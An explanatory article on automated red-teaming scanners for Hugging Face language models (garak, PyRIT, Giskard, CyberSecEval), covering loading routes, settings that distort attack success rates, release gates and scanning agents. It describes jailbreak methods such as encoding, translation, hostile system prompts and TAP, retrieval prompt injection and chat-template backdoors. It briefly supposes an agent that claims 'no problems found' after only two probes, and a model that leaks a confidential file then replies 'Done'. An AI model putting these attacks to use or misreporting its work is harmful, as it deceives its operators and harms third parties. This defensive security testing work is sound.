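# Automated vulnerability scans of Hugging Face language models: how scripts and AI agents run them, and what the results show

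## What is a language-model vulnerability scanner, and what does a wrapper add?

A language-model vulnerability scanner is a program that sends a large catalogue of adversarial prompts (inputs written to make a model misbehave) to a language model and labels the replies automatically. A typical user is a team that has downloaded a model and wants to know, before building on it, whether it will, for example, write malware on request or drop its instructions when a user tells it to. Several scanners are free, and Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared four of the most widely used in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*: garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval.

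Vulnerability scanning is a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, trace the term to warfare and cybersecurity. For language models, it usually means getting a model to misbehave in conversation. People first did this by hand, learning methods from each other on Twitter and Discord. Manual red-teaming is hard to repeat and depends heavily on the tester's skill.

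A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. A hosted chat service may filter what goes in and what comes out, but a downloaded model has only the refusals it learned in training, so whoever runs it is responsible for any further protection. Many such models reach their users through the Hub, Hugging Face's public repository of model weights, configuration files and tokenizers, which cut text into the units a model reads. A team can attack its own downloaded copy as hard as it likes without affecting anyone else's service. The scan tests how the model behaves, while other tools check the downloaded files for malicious code.

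### One test, step by step

garak is a command-line program that NVIDIA backs. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, a user who wants to scan a Hugging Face model has to give little more than the model's name on the Hub, and garak then tries every probe it has. Four kinds of component share the work: probes, generators, detectors and buffs.

One garak probe, for example, tests whether a model invents software packages. Models that write code sometimes import a package that does not exist, and an attacker who registers the invented name can put malicious code where a trusting programmer will install it. The probe supplies a prompt that asks for code and wraps it in a record called an attempt, which garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* defines as one unique try at breaking the target, the model under test. A buff may then alter the prompt, for instance by paraphrasing or translating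 it, though garak uses no buffs by default. The generator sends the prompt to the target. It also handles loading, authentication and dropped connections, so the probe works the same way whether the model is on a local disk or behind a web address. The target replies with code, and the generator adds the reply to the attempt.

Next, a component decides whether the attack worked. Brokman and colleagues call it the evaluator. In garak it is called a detector, and "evaluator" refers to the later step that turns the detector's labels into passes and fails. To check for invented packages, this component looks up the imported names in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and registers a hit when a name is missing.

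One reply reveals little, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. garak therefore collects several replies to each prompt, ten by default in NVIDIA's description. A coordinating component, the harness, works through the probes in turn, and the labels add up to an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that the evaluator labels successful. Counted over single replies, that is

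ASR = number of hits ÷ number of replies evaluated.

If 50 prompts produce 500 replies and the evaluator flags 60 of them, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12%. garak displays this result as 440/500 because it counts the replies that passed.

For the same run, garak also reports a per-prompt figure, hit@k, which estimates how often at least one of *k* replies to a prompt is a hit, averaged over the prompts. A prompt that breaks the model once in ten tries scores 10% at *k* = 1 and 100% at *k* = 10. The second score is the relevant one if an attacker can keep trying.

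### How far the comparison with nmap goes

garak's developers modelled its mechanics on nmap, a program from 1997 that finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. Probes send prompts in much the same way, and detectors analyse what comes back. For security staff who have never trained a model, this is a helpful way in.

The meaning of the result carries over less well. Two engineers who disagree about whether a network port accepts connections can send another packet to check. Another prompt won't settle whether a model's reply is harmful, because that depends on how harm is defined, and the definition depends on what the model is used for. Writing a working keylogger is a bad failure for a homework helper, but it may be what a firm that trains malware analysts needs.

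Derczynski and colleagues accept this and draw the strong conclusion that a model has no failure mode where nobody has set a policy for it. They argue that getting ugly text out of such a model may be bad form but isn't a security issue. On this view, a scan finds candidate failures, and the team has to check each one against its own policy. This seems right for offensive language but less convincing for invented software packages or leaked training data, which hardly any deployer would want under any policy.

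In practice, what counts as a vulnerability depends largely on the evaluator. Derczynski and colleagues tried out a probe in which one model provokes another into toxic language. They scored the replies with a toxicity classifier and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. The rates were 1.0% for GPT-3.5, 2.9% for GPT-4 and 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open-weight model. A different cutoff could change all of these rates even if the models stayed the same. Evaluators also misclassify replies under their own definitions. In a comparison by Brokman and colleagues, they had error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks.

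The analogy has other weak points. Microsoft (2024) observed when announcing PyRIT that repeating an attack on traditional software tends to give similar results, whereas a generative system can return different outputs for the same input. Also, nmap can check every port on a machine, but nobody has a complete list of the ways even a single model can fail, so a clean scan means only that the scanner's tests found nothing on that run.

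A model can also pass a test without having a defence against the attack. In NVIDIA's example, ChatGPT did much worse than an older GPT-3 variant on prompts that hide an instruction in encoded text. The older model was vulnerable to only two of the encodings, probably because it could not decode most of the others.

NVIDIA also compares garak to Metasploit, a shared collection of exploits for conventional software. That comparison better fits the catalogue of probes, because anyone who finds a new attack can add it as a short piece of Python, and other users can then run it against their own models.

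### Where the scanners came from

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, may be the oldest of the four. It began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts inside Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft already had an automation tool, Counterfit, but had designed it for classical machine learning. The company released PyRIT in February 2024 to speed up the work of specialists, and stressed that it does not replace manual red-teaming. Microsoft says that in one exercise on a Copilot system, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks, but the announcement gives no details that would let an outsider check this. Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* lists 1.1.0 as the current release.

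garak was already in circulation by then, since Microsoft's announcement acknowledges it; the paper by Derczynski and colleagues followed in June 2024. Most published attacks existed only as research code that needed heavy modification before it would run on another model. garak's developers wanted non-experts to be able to run these attacks against any model. They meant the tool for exploration, and they called it pointless to treat its results as a benchmark, a warning that anyone who ranks models by garak score runs up against. Development continues. The project's home page, NVIDIA's *garak*, promises further backing from the company, and NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* comes from a development build of version 0.17.2 dated 16 October 2026.

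Giskard, made by the company of the same name, began as a general tool for testing models. An earlier release, Giskard's *The testing framework dedicated to ML models, from tabular to LLMs*, covered both chat systems and models that make predictions from tables of data. Its second version could tailor attacks to an application. Given a description of a workshop-booking assistant, for example, one language model wrote requirements and another wrote prompts to violate them. But the software put everything into tables, which worked badly for long conversations, and it depended on so many other libraries that their versions conflicted. Messiaen and Berenstein (2026), in *Announcing Giskard OSS v3*, gave these as the reasons for a complete rewrite, which was then in beta. The rewrite has since reached version 3.0.1, and in Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems*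 a new package, giskard-scan, replaces the old scan for language models. Brokman and colleagues measured the old scan in 2024.

Unlike the other tools, CyberSecEval was built as a benchmark, by Meta. The first version, which *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) introduced in December 2023, tested how often coding assistants write insecure code and how readily they help with a cyberattack. Four months later, *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) added tests for abuse of code interpreters and for prompt injection, in which untrusted text carries instructions that override the application's own. Between 25% and 50% of the injection tests succeeded against each model in that study. The suite is now at version 4, which according to Meta also measures how well a model can repair vulnerable code or carry out attacks by itself. These tests of ability go beyond what a team needs to know about a model's weaknesses.

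Meta's description of version 4 is undated, so better evidence of current use comes from outside the company. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* adapts eight of the tasks to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, and reports results from April 2026 for five models. Its maintainers left two other prototypes out of the public suite. One of them only simulated the feedback from an attacker's commands.

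### Four levels of automation

A scanner automatically sends prompts to a model and labels the replies. Somebody still has to choose the settings, start the run and use the output. A wrapper is software around the scanner that takes over this work, and it can be a ten-line script or a commercial service. The table sorts the possibilities by who makes the decisions.

| Level | Who chooses the tests | Who reads the result |
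|---|---|---|
| A person typing commands | That person, or the scanner's defaults | The same person, who can open the logs |
| A fixed script or build job | Whoever wrote the script, in advance | Often a rule in the script, such as a maximum ASR; a person when the rule trips |
| A platform service | The customer, from the provider's menu | The customer, through the provider's report |
| An orchestrating agent | A language model, during the work | The language model first, then a person who reads its account |

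A build job is a task that runs automatically, typically whenever somebody changes the software. It has the advantage of running the same tests every time, but it needs upkeep. For example, garak's developers have deprecated the option that older scripts use to select probes and replaced it with another. At the platform level, the user mostly fills in a configuration. In Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, the user specifies the target, which can be a bare model or a model with its guardrails, and a second model to act as judge.

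An orchestrating agent is a language model that operates the scanner through tools and decides what to run next. For example, if encoded prompts succeed in a short first run, the agent can run more tests of that kind and skip others. The drawback is that two runs may no longer contain the same tests.

Running the scanner from a script or an agent does not by itself make the labels more accurate. A person who opens the log of hits may notice that the evaluator has counted a refusal as a successful attack. A build job that only compares the ASR with a limit will stop the release if such errors push the ASR over that limit. An agent could catch the mistake if it reads the model's replies, but not if it sees only the totals.

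A scanner can use language models without the scan being agentic in this sense. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, one model writes each new prompt based on the target's last reply and another scores the answers, until the attack succeeds or reaches a stopping point. A security professional still chooses the goal and the strategy, whereas in an agentic scan the orchestrating agent also makes those choices.

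Vendors mostly use "agentic" to describe the target, which adds to the confusion. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines how well PyRIT can attack autonomous systems through threats such as memory poisoning and tool misuse, and Giskard uses the word in the same way. Microsoft (2025) sells an "AI Red Teaming Agent" that runs PyRIT's reusable attack strategies against both models and agents; by that description, it belongs among the platform services. When a language model operates the scanner, "agentic" describes the operator, and the target may be a plain chat model with no tools or memory, since garak only needs a target that takes a prompt and returns text.

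## How does the pipeline load a Hugging Face model and send it prompts?

A model on the Hub is a folder of files, so a separate program, the runtime, has to load its weights into memory before it can answer a scanner's prompts. For a chat model, the runtime also places each prompt in a chat template, a pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The tokenizer splits the result into tokens, the model generates new tokens one at a time, and the tokenizer turns those back into text. The runtime can run inside the scanner, on a local server or on another company's servers.

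garak selects the route with two options, `target_type` for the kind of connection and `target_name` for the particular model. Older instructions from NVIDIA have `model_type` and `model_name` instead. The user guide is also out of date: garak's *Using generators* still shows the old names and puts the connection type under `--model_name`. Anyone who repairs an old script should go by NVIDIA's command-line reference, which has the current pair.

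| Where the model runs | `target_type` | `target_name` |
|---|---|---|
| In garak's own process | `huggingface` | Name on the Hub |
| On a private Hugging Face endpoint | `huggingface.InferenceEndpoint` | Address of the endpoint |
| On a local server with OpenAI's interface | `openai.OpenAICompatible` | Name of the model on that server |
| In llama.cpp | `ggml` | Path of the converted file |
| In Ollama | `llm` | Name of the model in the `llm` tool |

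### Loading the weights in the scanner's own process

The simplest route uses transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models. garak loads the weights into its own process and calls the model directly. By default, according to garak's reference, it uses 16-bit numbers, samples replies at random and stops each one after 150 new tokens, a little over 100 English words. The reference suggests `huggingface.Model` for models that don't work well with the standard interface.

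PyRIT's counterpart is `HuggingFaceChatTarget`, which also uses transformers, as Microsoft's source code shows. The user passes either `model_id`, the model's name on the Hub, or `model_path` for a local copy. `torch_dtype` sets the number format, and `device_map` distributes the model over the available hardware.

### Calling a hosted copy

A team without a suitable graphics processor (GPU) can send its prompts to a hosted copy of the model. Hugging Face's *HF Inference* explains that the company's own service has mostly run small models on ordinary processors since July 2025, and its examples of language models are BERT and GPT-2. Many tutorials are therefore out of date, because they assume that Hugging Face itself will run almost any public model. Hugging Face forwards requests for current chat models to outside companies, as its *Inference Providers documentation* shows.

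garak's older option for this route, `huggingface.InferenceAPI`, may therefore fail. garak's reference still lists the service's former web address. In a forum thread, *Serverless Inference API always returns 404, even for public models*, a user got nothing but "not found" errors from that address, although the same model ran locally. The request format is a further obstacle. The developers of huggingfaceR, a package for the R language, report that only Hugging Face's own service accepts the older format, while chat requests go through a router that follows OpenAI's. For a current chat model, garak's OpenAI-compatible connection is probably the better choice. A wrapper can check beforehand whether any provider serves the model, because Hugging Face's model information then includes the status "warm".

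A team that uses a hosted copy gives up some control over what it tests. *ASCII Attack* (2026) tested eleven open-weight models, ten locally and one through a provider that served it in an 8-bit format. The paper recommends treating a hosted model's chat template as unknown, since the provider may substitute its own. A private endpoint, which Hugging Face runs for a single customer, avoids part of this problem.

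### Serving the weights locally

A local server such as vLLM runs the model on the team's own hardware but separately from the scanner. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* describes a single command that loads a Hub model and serves it through an interface in OpenAI's format. Any scanner that can call OpenAI's models can then test the model.

garak's defaults on this route need attention before the first run. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, is 0.7, and the limit is again 150 tokens. garak also asks the server to end every reply at the first "#" or semicolon. A semicolon ends most statements in C, and "#" opens a comment in Python, so a test for malware may see only the first line of a program. The detector could then pass a reply that it would have flagged in full. garak's documentation of the in-process route lists no such stop characters, so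 the same weights may score differently there. A user can change the list in the configuration.

### Running a converted file

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, reads the same format. To use llama.cpp, garak needs the path of the model file and an environment variable that points to the program. Garak can connect to Ollama through `llm`, a separate tool that manages connections to models.

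People usually quantize a model when they convert it, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The file in NVIDIA's example has 4-bit weights. Conversion can also lose the developer's recommended sampling settings, which many Hub repositories store in `generation_config.json`. The vLLM server applies these settings by default. According to the documentation of *vllm* (2026), a package for programs that connect to such servers, repackaging as GGUF typically drops the file, and other local servers then use their own presets.

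### Settings that change the thing under test

The owner of a Hub repository can replace the weights, tokenizer or chat template at any time, so a scan that specifies only the repository's name may download a different version from the one scanned before. Specifying a commit hash, which identifies one saved state of the repository, prevents this. KServe, a platform for serving models, has separate options for the model's revision and the tokenizer's. The tokenizer's revision matters too because its configuration usually contains the chat template. KServe also defaults to 16-bit numbers on a GPU and 32-bit numbers on a CPU, so moving a build job to a different machine can change the target's precision.

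Most models include their chat template, but *ASCII Attack* found that Gemma 4 31B got its template from Ollama. The study sent 640 prompts to this model twice, once with the template and once without. On the attack prompts, 0.3% of the replies were degenerate with the template and 76.9% without it, and almost all of the degenerate replies were endless repetitions. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 1.6% of the replies to the attack prompts with the template and 19.7% without it. Most of the text flagged without the template was gibberish.

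The experiment therefore can't show how much a template affects safety, but it shows that a scan without the template can produce an alarming score that has little to do with harm. *ASCII Attack* recommends recording the runtime's name and exact version. vLLM can also return the full text it passed to the model, including the template, which makes a missing template easy to spot.

The **system prompt** is the text in which a deployer tells the model how to behave. Unless the user supplies a different one, garak sends chat models the sentence "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt" where it can. No real product would use this prompt, so the model may behave differently in the scan than under the team's own instructions.

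Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, tested how text added to a request affects the attack success rate (ASR). They sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, to seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They switched three elements on and off: a system prompt that asks for harmless behaviour, an instruction on how the answer should begin, and an attack. Even small changes to the prompt altered the ASR significantly.

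At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less likely ones. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts had replies with different labels.

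For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose labels changed rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of these changes are noise from the judge, and requests for copyrighted text were much less stable than the rest, but the rise is still a good reason to collect several replies per prompt. Larsen found one reply sufficient at temperature 0 and recommends at least three at higher temperatures.

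**Reply length.** garak's 150-token limit can cut off a reply after a cautious introduction, before any harmful content appears. The example in NVIDIA's *Manage Audit Targets*, instructions for a platform that runs garak, allows 1,024 tokens. Models that reason before they answer need an even higher limit. In *ASCII Attack*, GPT-OSS 20B returned 97 empty answers, probably because its reasoning had used all the allowed tokens. The judges counted these as harmless, which may have made the model look slightly safer than it is.

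### What quantization and fine-tuning do to safety results

Quantization changes a model's weights, so scan results for the original may not hold for the smaller copy. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared two small Qwen3 models in their original 16-bit format (BF16) with copies quantized to 8 bits (INT8) and to 4 bits by two methods, AWQ and plain INT4. SORRY-Bench consists of requests that a model should refuse, and DeceptionBench tests whether a model will go along with deceptive requests. A judge model labelled the replies. Lower scores in the table are better.

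| Format | Qwen3-4B, deception rate | Qwen3-4B, unsafe requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B, unsafe requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B, incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 42.67% | 14.67% | 56.67% | 3.11% |
| INT8 | 47.00% | 13.33% | 59.78% | 3.78% |
| AWQ | 45.33% | 11.00% | 60.22% | 7.55% |
| INT4 | 53.67% | 19.00% | 77.56% | 42% |

The clearest result for the larger model is the 11-point rise in deception under INT4. The increase in unsafe requests fulfilled is weaker evidence, since it was 13 more replies out of 300, and the figure fell under AWQ. The smaller model seems to have stopped refusing under INT4, but 42% of its replies there were incoherent by a test for repeated phrases, so the judge may have counted some incoherent replies as compliance. Agnihotri and colleagues' multiple-choice tests did not show the same uneven damage, so a developer who checks a quantized model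 only on such tests could miss it.

Other research is divided. *MOMAT* (2026) describes quantized models as far more susceptible to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies of the usual method, which compresses a finished model without further training, and finds the evidence inconclusive. One of those studies found that moderate compression may improve resistance to jailbreaks. The review finds more consistent damage when training continues during quantization. The effect seems to depend on the model and the method, so a team can check its own case by scanning the exact file it plans to release.

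Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, calls for the same precaution. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. Developers have tried to repair such damage, but how well a repair works may depend on the chat template. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026), one repair method left Llama-2 with an ASR of 3.1% when the defence used the same template as the harmful fine-tuning, and 46.3% when it used a different one. A scan that uses only one template could give badly misleading results for such a model.

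Quantization can also help restore a model's refusals. *Q-realign* (2026) does this while compressing a fine-tuned model to 8 bits. Across fine-tuning sets with up to 20% harmful examples, its average harmful score was 7.64%, about 5 points lower than that of the best competing method.

### How long a scan takes

Suppose a scan sends 1,800 prompts, about as many as seven garak probes produce at the preferred limit of 256 each. garak's core configuration asks for five replies per prompt, although NVIDIA's introduction gives ten. With 300 tokens per reply, the target has to generate

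1,800 × 5 × 300 = 2,700,000 tokens.

At 1,000 tokens a second this takes 45 minutes, and at 30 tokens a second it takes 25 hours. A team could run the faster scan after every change to the model, but would probably run the slower one over a weekend. Halving the reply limit to 150 tokens, garak's default, would roughly halve the time but cut off anything later in the reply.

The two speeds often differ mainly because of batching, which means generating many replies at once. When a GPU generates one reply at a time, it has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory for every token, and most of its computing power sits idle. In a batch of 32 replies, each reading of the weights produces 32 tokens, one per reply. If each reply still ran at 30 tokens a second, the total would be 960 tokens a second. Real gains are smaller because each unfinished reply takes up memory and the GPU eventually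 reaches its computing limit.

By default, garak sends one request at a time, so a fast server doesn't help. The `parallel_attempts` setting makes it send many prompts together, while `parallel_requests` makes it send several copies of one prompt. garak's maintainers usually find `parallel_attempts` faster. When garak runs the model in-process, it can generate the five replies to a prompt together but does not work on different prompts in parallel, which is a strong reason to use a local server for large scans. Larsen generated his 70,080 replies in batches with vLLM.

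Batching helps less with adaptive probes, because each prompt depends on the previous reply. The calculation also leaves out the evaluator's running time, which can be long if the evaluator is a language model.

### Files that run code when the model loads

Loading an unfamiliar model can be dangerous even before the scanner sends any prompts. Developers have long saved PyTorch weights in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call other functions, so a malicious file can run commands on the computer that opens it. Some repositories also contain Python code for unusual model designs. The transformers library runs this code only if `trust_remote_code` is on, but other software may turn it on for the user. MASEval, an evaluation library, turns it on by default in its scorer for Hugging Face models.

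A behavioural scan will not find this kind of attack because it checks only the model's replies. A model can answer every prompt normally while code from its repository copies the access tokens on the machine. If the scanner loads the model in its own process, the hostile code runs there too and could falsify the results.

File scanners inspect a pickle file without executing it and look for calls that a set of weights should not need. Hugging Face runs such checks on uploads to the Hub. These checks can miss new attacks, so it is safer to avoid pickle. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, with no instructions to execute. It does not protect against code elsewhere in the repository, so a cautious team leaves `trust_remote_code` off or reads the code first. An isolated machine without passwords or internet access limits the damage if malicious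 code still runs.

A model stored in a safe file format can still misbehave. Someone may have trained the weights to respond badly to a secret phrase, and safetensors will store those weights like any others. An attacker can also use the chat template, which can add text that the user never sees. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) argues for controlling who writes templates and where they come from. A behavioural scan could expose such a backdoor only if one of its prompts happened to contain the trigger.

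### From bare weights to a deployed application

Scanning a model on its own is most informative when users will also run it on its own. This is common on phones and other small devices, where quantized models typically run without a second safety model or monitoring on a server, as *MOMAT* points out. A company's chat assistant, by contrast, may filter prompts and replies, add documents from a search and let the model use tools, and each of these changes what an attacker can achieve.

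Even without a filter, the text around the user's prompt can change how often a model refuses malicious requests. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* compared plain models with the same models given a system prompt and a chat template that both stressed safety. Together, these raised the refusal rate on malicious prompts by 12.5% on average, and the models still answered every harmless test prompt. A scan run without the system prompt and template would have missed this improvement.

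Some applications use retrieval, which looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, so an attacker can inject instructions by planting a document. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), one attack of this kind became much less successful when the application used a different prompt template, so results for one retrieval system may not apply to another. When a model can use tools, a detector that reads only its replies will miss a harmful action if, for example, the model sends a confidential file to a stranger and then replies "Done".

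garak can test the whole application through its REST connection, which works with most web services. The user specifies the address, the access key, where the prompt goes in the request and which field of the response contains the reply. The same probes then pass through the application's filters and system prompt. It is worth running them against the bare model too. If the attacks succeed 20% of the time on the bare model and 3% on the application, most of the protection lies outside the weights, and an attacker who gets past it faces the weaker model.

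## How do scripts, services and AI agents operate the scanner?

Once the scanner can reach the model, a build job or an orchestrating agent can run scans. Agents differ widely in how much they decide. One described below can only start garak's existing probes, while another writes the program that carries out the attacks.

### A fixed job that can stop a release

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model from the Hub and releases a new version every two weeks. An automatic check before each release could go like this:

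1. A team member saves new weights, a new chat template or a new system prompt, which starts the job.
2. The job loads that exact version and asks it a harmless question to confirm that it answers.
3. A script starts the scan from a saved configuration, which sets the tests, the number of replies per prompt and the highest acceptable ASR.
4. The scanner produces a log of prompts and replies, a report and a score, and the script copies them to permanent storage.
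5. If the ASR is above the limit, the script exits with an error and the build system stops the release.

Red Hat sells a platform that supplies most of these parts. Its EvalHub service, described in *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub*, accepts a test request over the network, runs the tests and returns the scores. EvalHub can run several evaluation programs, including garak, and is generally available in version 3.5 of Red Hat's AI platform. The same release shows garak results for the models in Red Hat's catalogue. Those results help a customer choose a model, but they don't cover a copy that the customer then fine-tunes.

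Red Hat has also built a more elaborate testing harness around garak, after buying the firm Chatterbox Labs. It introduced the harness as a technology preview in Red Hat AI 3.4. Red Hat calls it an automated risk assessment in the documentation and still advises against using it in production. NVIDIA's platform for running garak and Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent are broadly similar services.

Besides the target and the judge model, Red Hat's risk assessment needs a third model that writes the test requests. The third model produces requests in eight categories of harm, such as fraud, malware and self-harm, and varies the writing style, the region and the kind of person asking. The target first receives each request unchanged. If it refuses, the request goes through a series of attacks:

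- hostile system prompts
- the same with statistical changes to the system prompt, the request or both
- translation, by default into Mandarin
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request in the light of the target's replies

The scanner stops testing a request as soon as one attack works. TAP runs only on requests for which all the other attacks failed, which saves time because TAP needs many calls to several models.

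The assessment's ASR is the share of requests that succeeded by any method. If 8 of 80 requests succeed unchanged and the attacks break another 12, the ASR is 20 ÷ 80 = 25%, however many attempts the attacks needed. An ordinary garak scan counts each reply separately, so a limit that works for one scan may be far too strict or too lax for the other.

The translation attack downloads language models from Hugging Face, so on a cluster without internet access the team has to supply them in advance or turn the attack off. If the replies to the remaining attacks stay the same, turning it off can lower the attack success rate (ASR) but not raise it. A model could therefore seem to improve between two releases because the second scan left out the translation attack.

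New test requests can also change the score. By default, the platform reuses the requests from an earlier run if the harm categories haven't changed, but this relies on a cache that someone may clear. For a release check, it seems better for a team to supply its own file of requests, which skips the writing step and fixes the number of requests. Without that file, the number per category depends on the settings. The default is 30 for the writing process and 10 for the EvalHub job.

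### Setting the limit

EvalHub compares each score with a threshold and returns a pass or a fail, but the build script has to turn a fail into an error that stops the release. Some EvalHub settings can make the check much weaker than it looks.

EvalHub assumes that higher scores are better unless a benchmark has the setting `lower_is_better`, which an ASR needs. If a team added its own benchmark with a threshold of 0.10 and forgot this setting, a model with an ASR of 40% would pass and a model with an ASR of 5% would fail. Running the check once on a model with known weaknesses would expose the mistake.

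A job with several benchmarks also gets an overall score, the weighted average of their scores. For example, if higher is better on two benchmarks, a score of 0.9 with a weight of 3 and a score of 0.3 with a weight of 1 average 0.75, which passes a threshold of 0.7 despite the poor second result. A script that requires a pass on every benchmark separately is safer.

None of EvalHub's three built-in suites includes a garak scan. The two safety suites consist of standard question sets such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The documentation is slightly confusing on this point because its example of a suite that includes garak uses the name of one of these safety suites. A team that wants adversarial prompts has to build its own suite and add garak's tests to it.

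EvalHub keeps its data in memory and loses it on a restart unless an administrator chooses another database. Red Hat recommends PostgreSQL for production. EvalHub can also send logs and results to a registry, a separate store that usually holds software images, so the evidence for a release doesn't depend on EvalHub's own database.

### An agent with five tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets language models call outside tools. Garak-MCP, a small open-source program, uses it to connect garak to AI assistants such as Claude Desktop and the one in the code editor Cursor. *MCP Server For Garak LLM Vulnerability Scanner*, a copy of the project description in Glama's directory, lists five tools.

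| Tool | What the agent supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `list_model_types` | Nothing | Ollama, OpenAI, Hugging Face and GGML |
| `list_models` | A model type | The available models of that type |
| `list_garak_probes` | Nothing | The available probes |
| `run_attack` | A model type, a model and a probe | A list of vulnerabilities found |
| `get_report` | Nothing | The location of the last run's report |

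A developer might ask the assistant whether the model on her laptop invents software packages. The assistant can look up the model and the matching probe, call `run_attack` and explain the result, so the developer doesn't need to know garak's commands or the names of its probes.

`run_attack` is convenient, but it doesn't let the agent set the temperature, the reply limit, the number of replies or the system prompt. If garak's 150-token default cut off the harmful part of a reply, the agent would see only that the probe found nothing. Each call runs one probe, so the agent also decides how many probes to run, and it could report "no problems found" after running only two.

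`get_report` returns the location of the report file, so the agent needs another tool to open it. It returns the location for only the most recent run, so after five separate probe runs, the agent or user has to know where the other four reports are.

Garak-MCP lists Hugging Face as a supported model type, but the version that Glama reproduces still has testing and validating Hugging Face models among its future steps. OpenAI and GGML models are also among those steps, and Ollama is the only supported type that isn't. Before relying on Garak-MCP for a Hub model, a user would be wise to run the same probe through it and from garak's command line, then compare the logs.

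Red Hat's *Use EvalHub with AI coding agents* describes another MCP connection, which lets a coding agent find evaluation programs and submit, monitor or cancel EvalHub jobs. Red Hat's *Technology Preview features* lists this connection among the features the company doesn't yet recommend for production. Unlike Garak-MCP, which starts garak on the user's machine, EvalHub runs the job on a server and stores the result there, so a person can look up the score without relying on the agent's account of it.

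### An agent that writes the attack program

Garak-MCP can start only the probes that garak already has. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a more ambitious agent from their security company, Dreadnode. The operator states an objective in ordinary language, and the agent writes and runs a Python program to pursue it. A typical session has these steps:

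1. The agent reads the objective, which may name the target, the attack method and the number of rounds. It also has a record of what the session has already tried.
2. It selects an attack, any changes to the wording or format of the request, and a way to score the replies. It then writes these choices into a Python script.
3. It runs the script and reports on progress.
4. It reads the output files and collects the best scores, the ASR and the number of tries.
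5. It registers the findings on Dreadnode's platform together with the full record of the run, and gives the operator a summary.

The operator can then ask for a different attack, and the agent keeps the same target and goal. On request, the agent also retrieves the most successful prompt from the last run.

The scripts draw on more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. An attack, such as TAP, is a procedure for finding a prompt that works. A transform changes the form of a request, for instance by encoding it or translating it into a language in which models have had little safety training. A scorer evaluates the result. Most of the attacks are for language models, but four are for conventional machine-learning systems such as image classifiers, and one combines images, sound and text.

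The catalogue's 45 attacks and 450 transforms can form 20,250 pairs, although many make no sense, such as a text cipher in an attack on an image classifier. In a case study on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the agent used three attacks and four transforms, as well as untransformed requests. The size of the catalogue is therefore a poor guide to how much any one run covers.

Dheekonda and colleagues say their agent differs from other tools because the operator describes a goal instead of writing code. They don't claim that the attacks set it apart. Much of the catalogue comes from published research, and some transforms come from PyRIT. They argue that attacks have become harder to use as their number has grown, because an operator has to know what each one does, set its parameters and start again when it fails. Their argument is plausible for a newcomer, but an experienced team that already has working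 scripts would gain less.

The script remains after the session, and a person can read it, change it or run it again without the agent. A team can therefore have the agent explore a new model, then add the scripts that found something to its release check. Dheekonda and colleagues say that a team can reproduce an exploratory session this way without loss of fidelity, which is true of the procedure and its settings. However, TAP and similar attacks write new prompts on each run, so a second run may not find the same weakness.

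### Misread objectives

An AI agent that decides which tests to run can choose the wrong ones. Dheekonda and colleagues list misreading objectives and choosing poor strategies among the practical concerns with their own agent. They do not report how often these errors occur, and they did not compare the agent's choices with those of experts.

If someone asks an AI agent to test "the support assistant", the agent might scan only the underlying model, without the assistant's system prompt and filters. The report could then be accurate about the model but not cover the assistant that the person wanted tested.

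The best protection is a configuration saved before the run begins. It records the target's address, the model's commit hash, the tests, the number of replies and the sampling settings. An ordinary program can check it against a **schema**, a list of required fields and permitted values, and reject a file that lacks a commit hash or has an address the team hasn't approved. The schema check doesn't show whether the tests fit the question being asked, so a person should read the configuration before a first or expensive run.

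### Scans that fail without looking like failures

A scan can also produce a good score because it never properly reached the model. Red Hat's risk assessment counts any HTTP error from the target as a refusal, without passing it to the judge. The rule probably exists because some guardrails block a harmful request by returning an error. But errors from an overloaded server or a rejected password also count as refusals.

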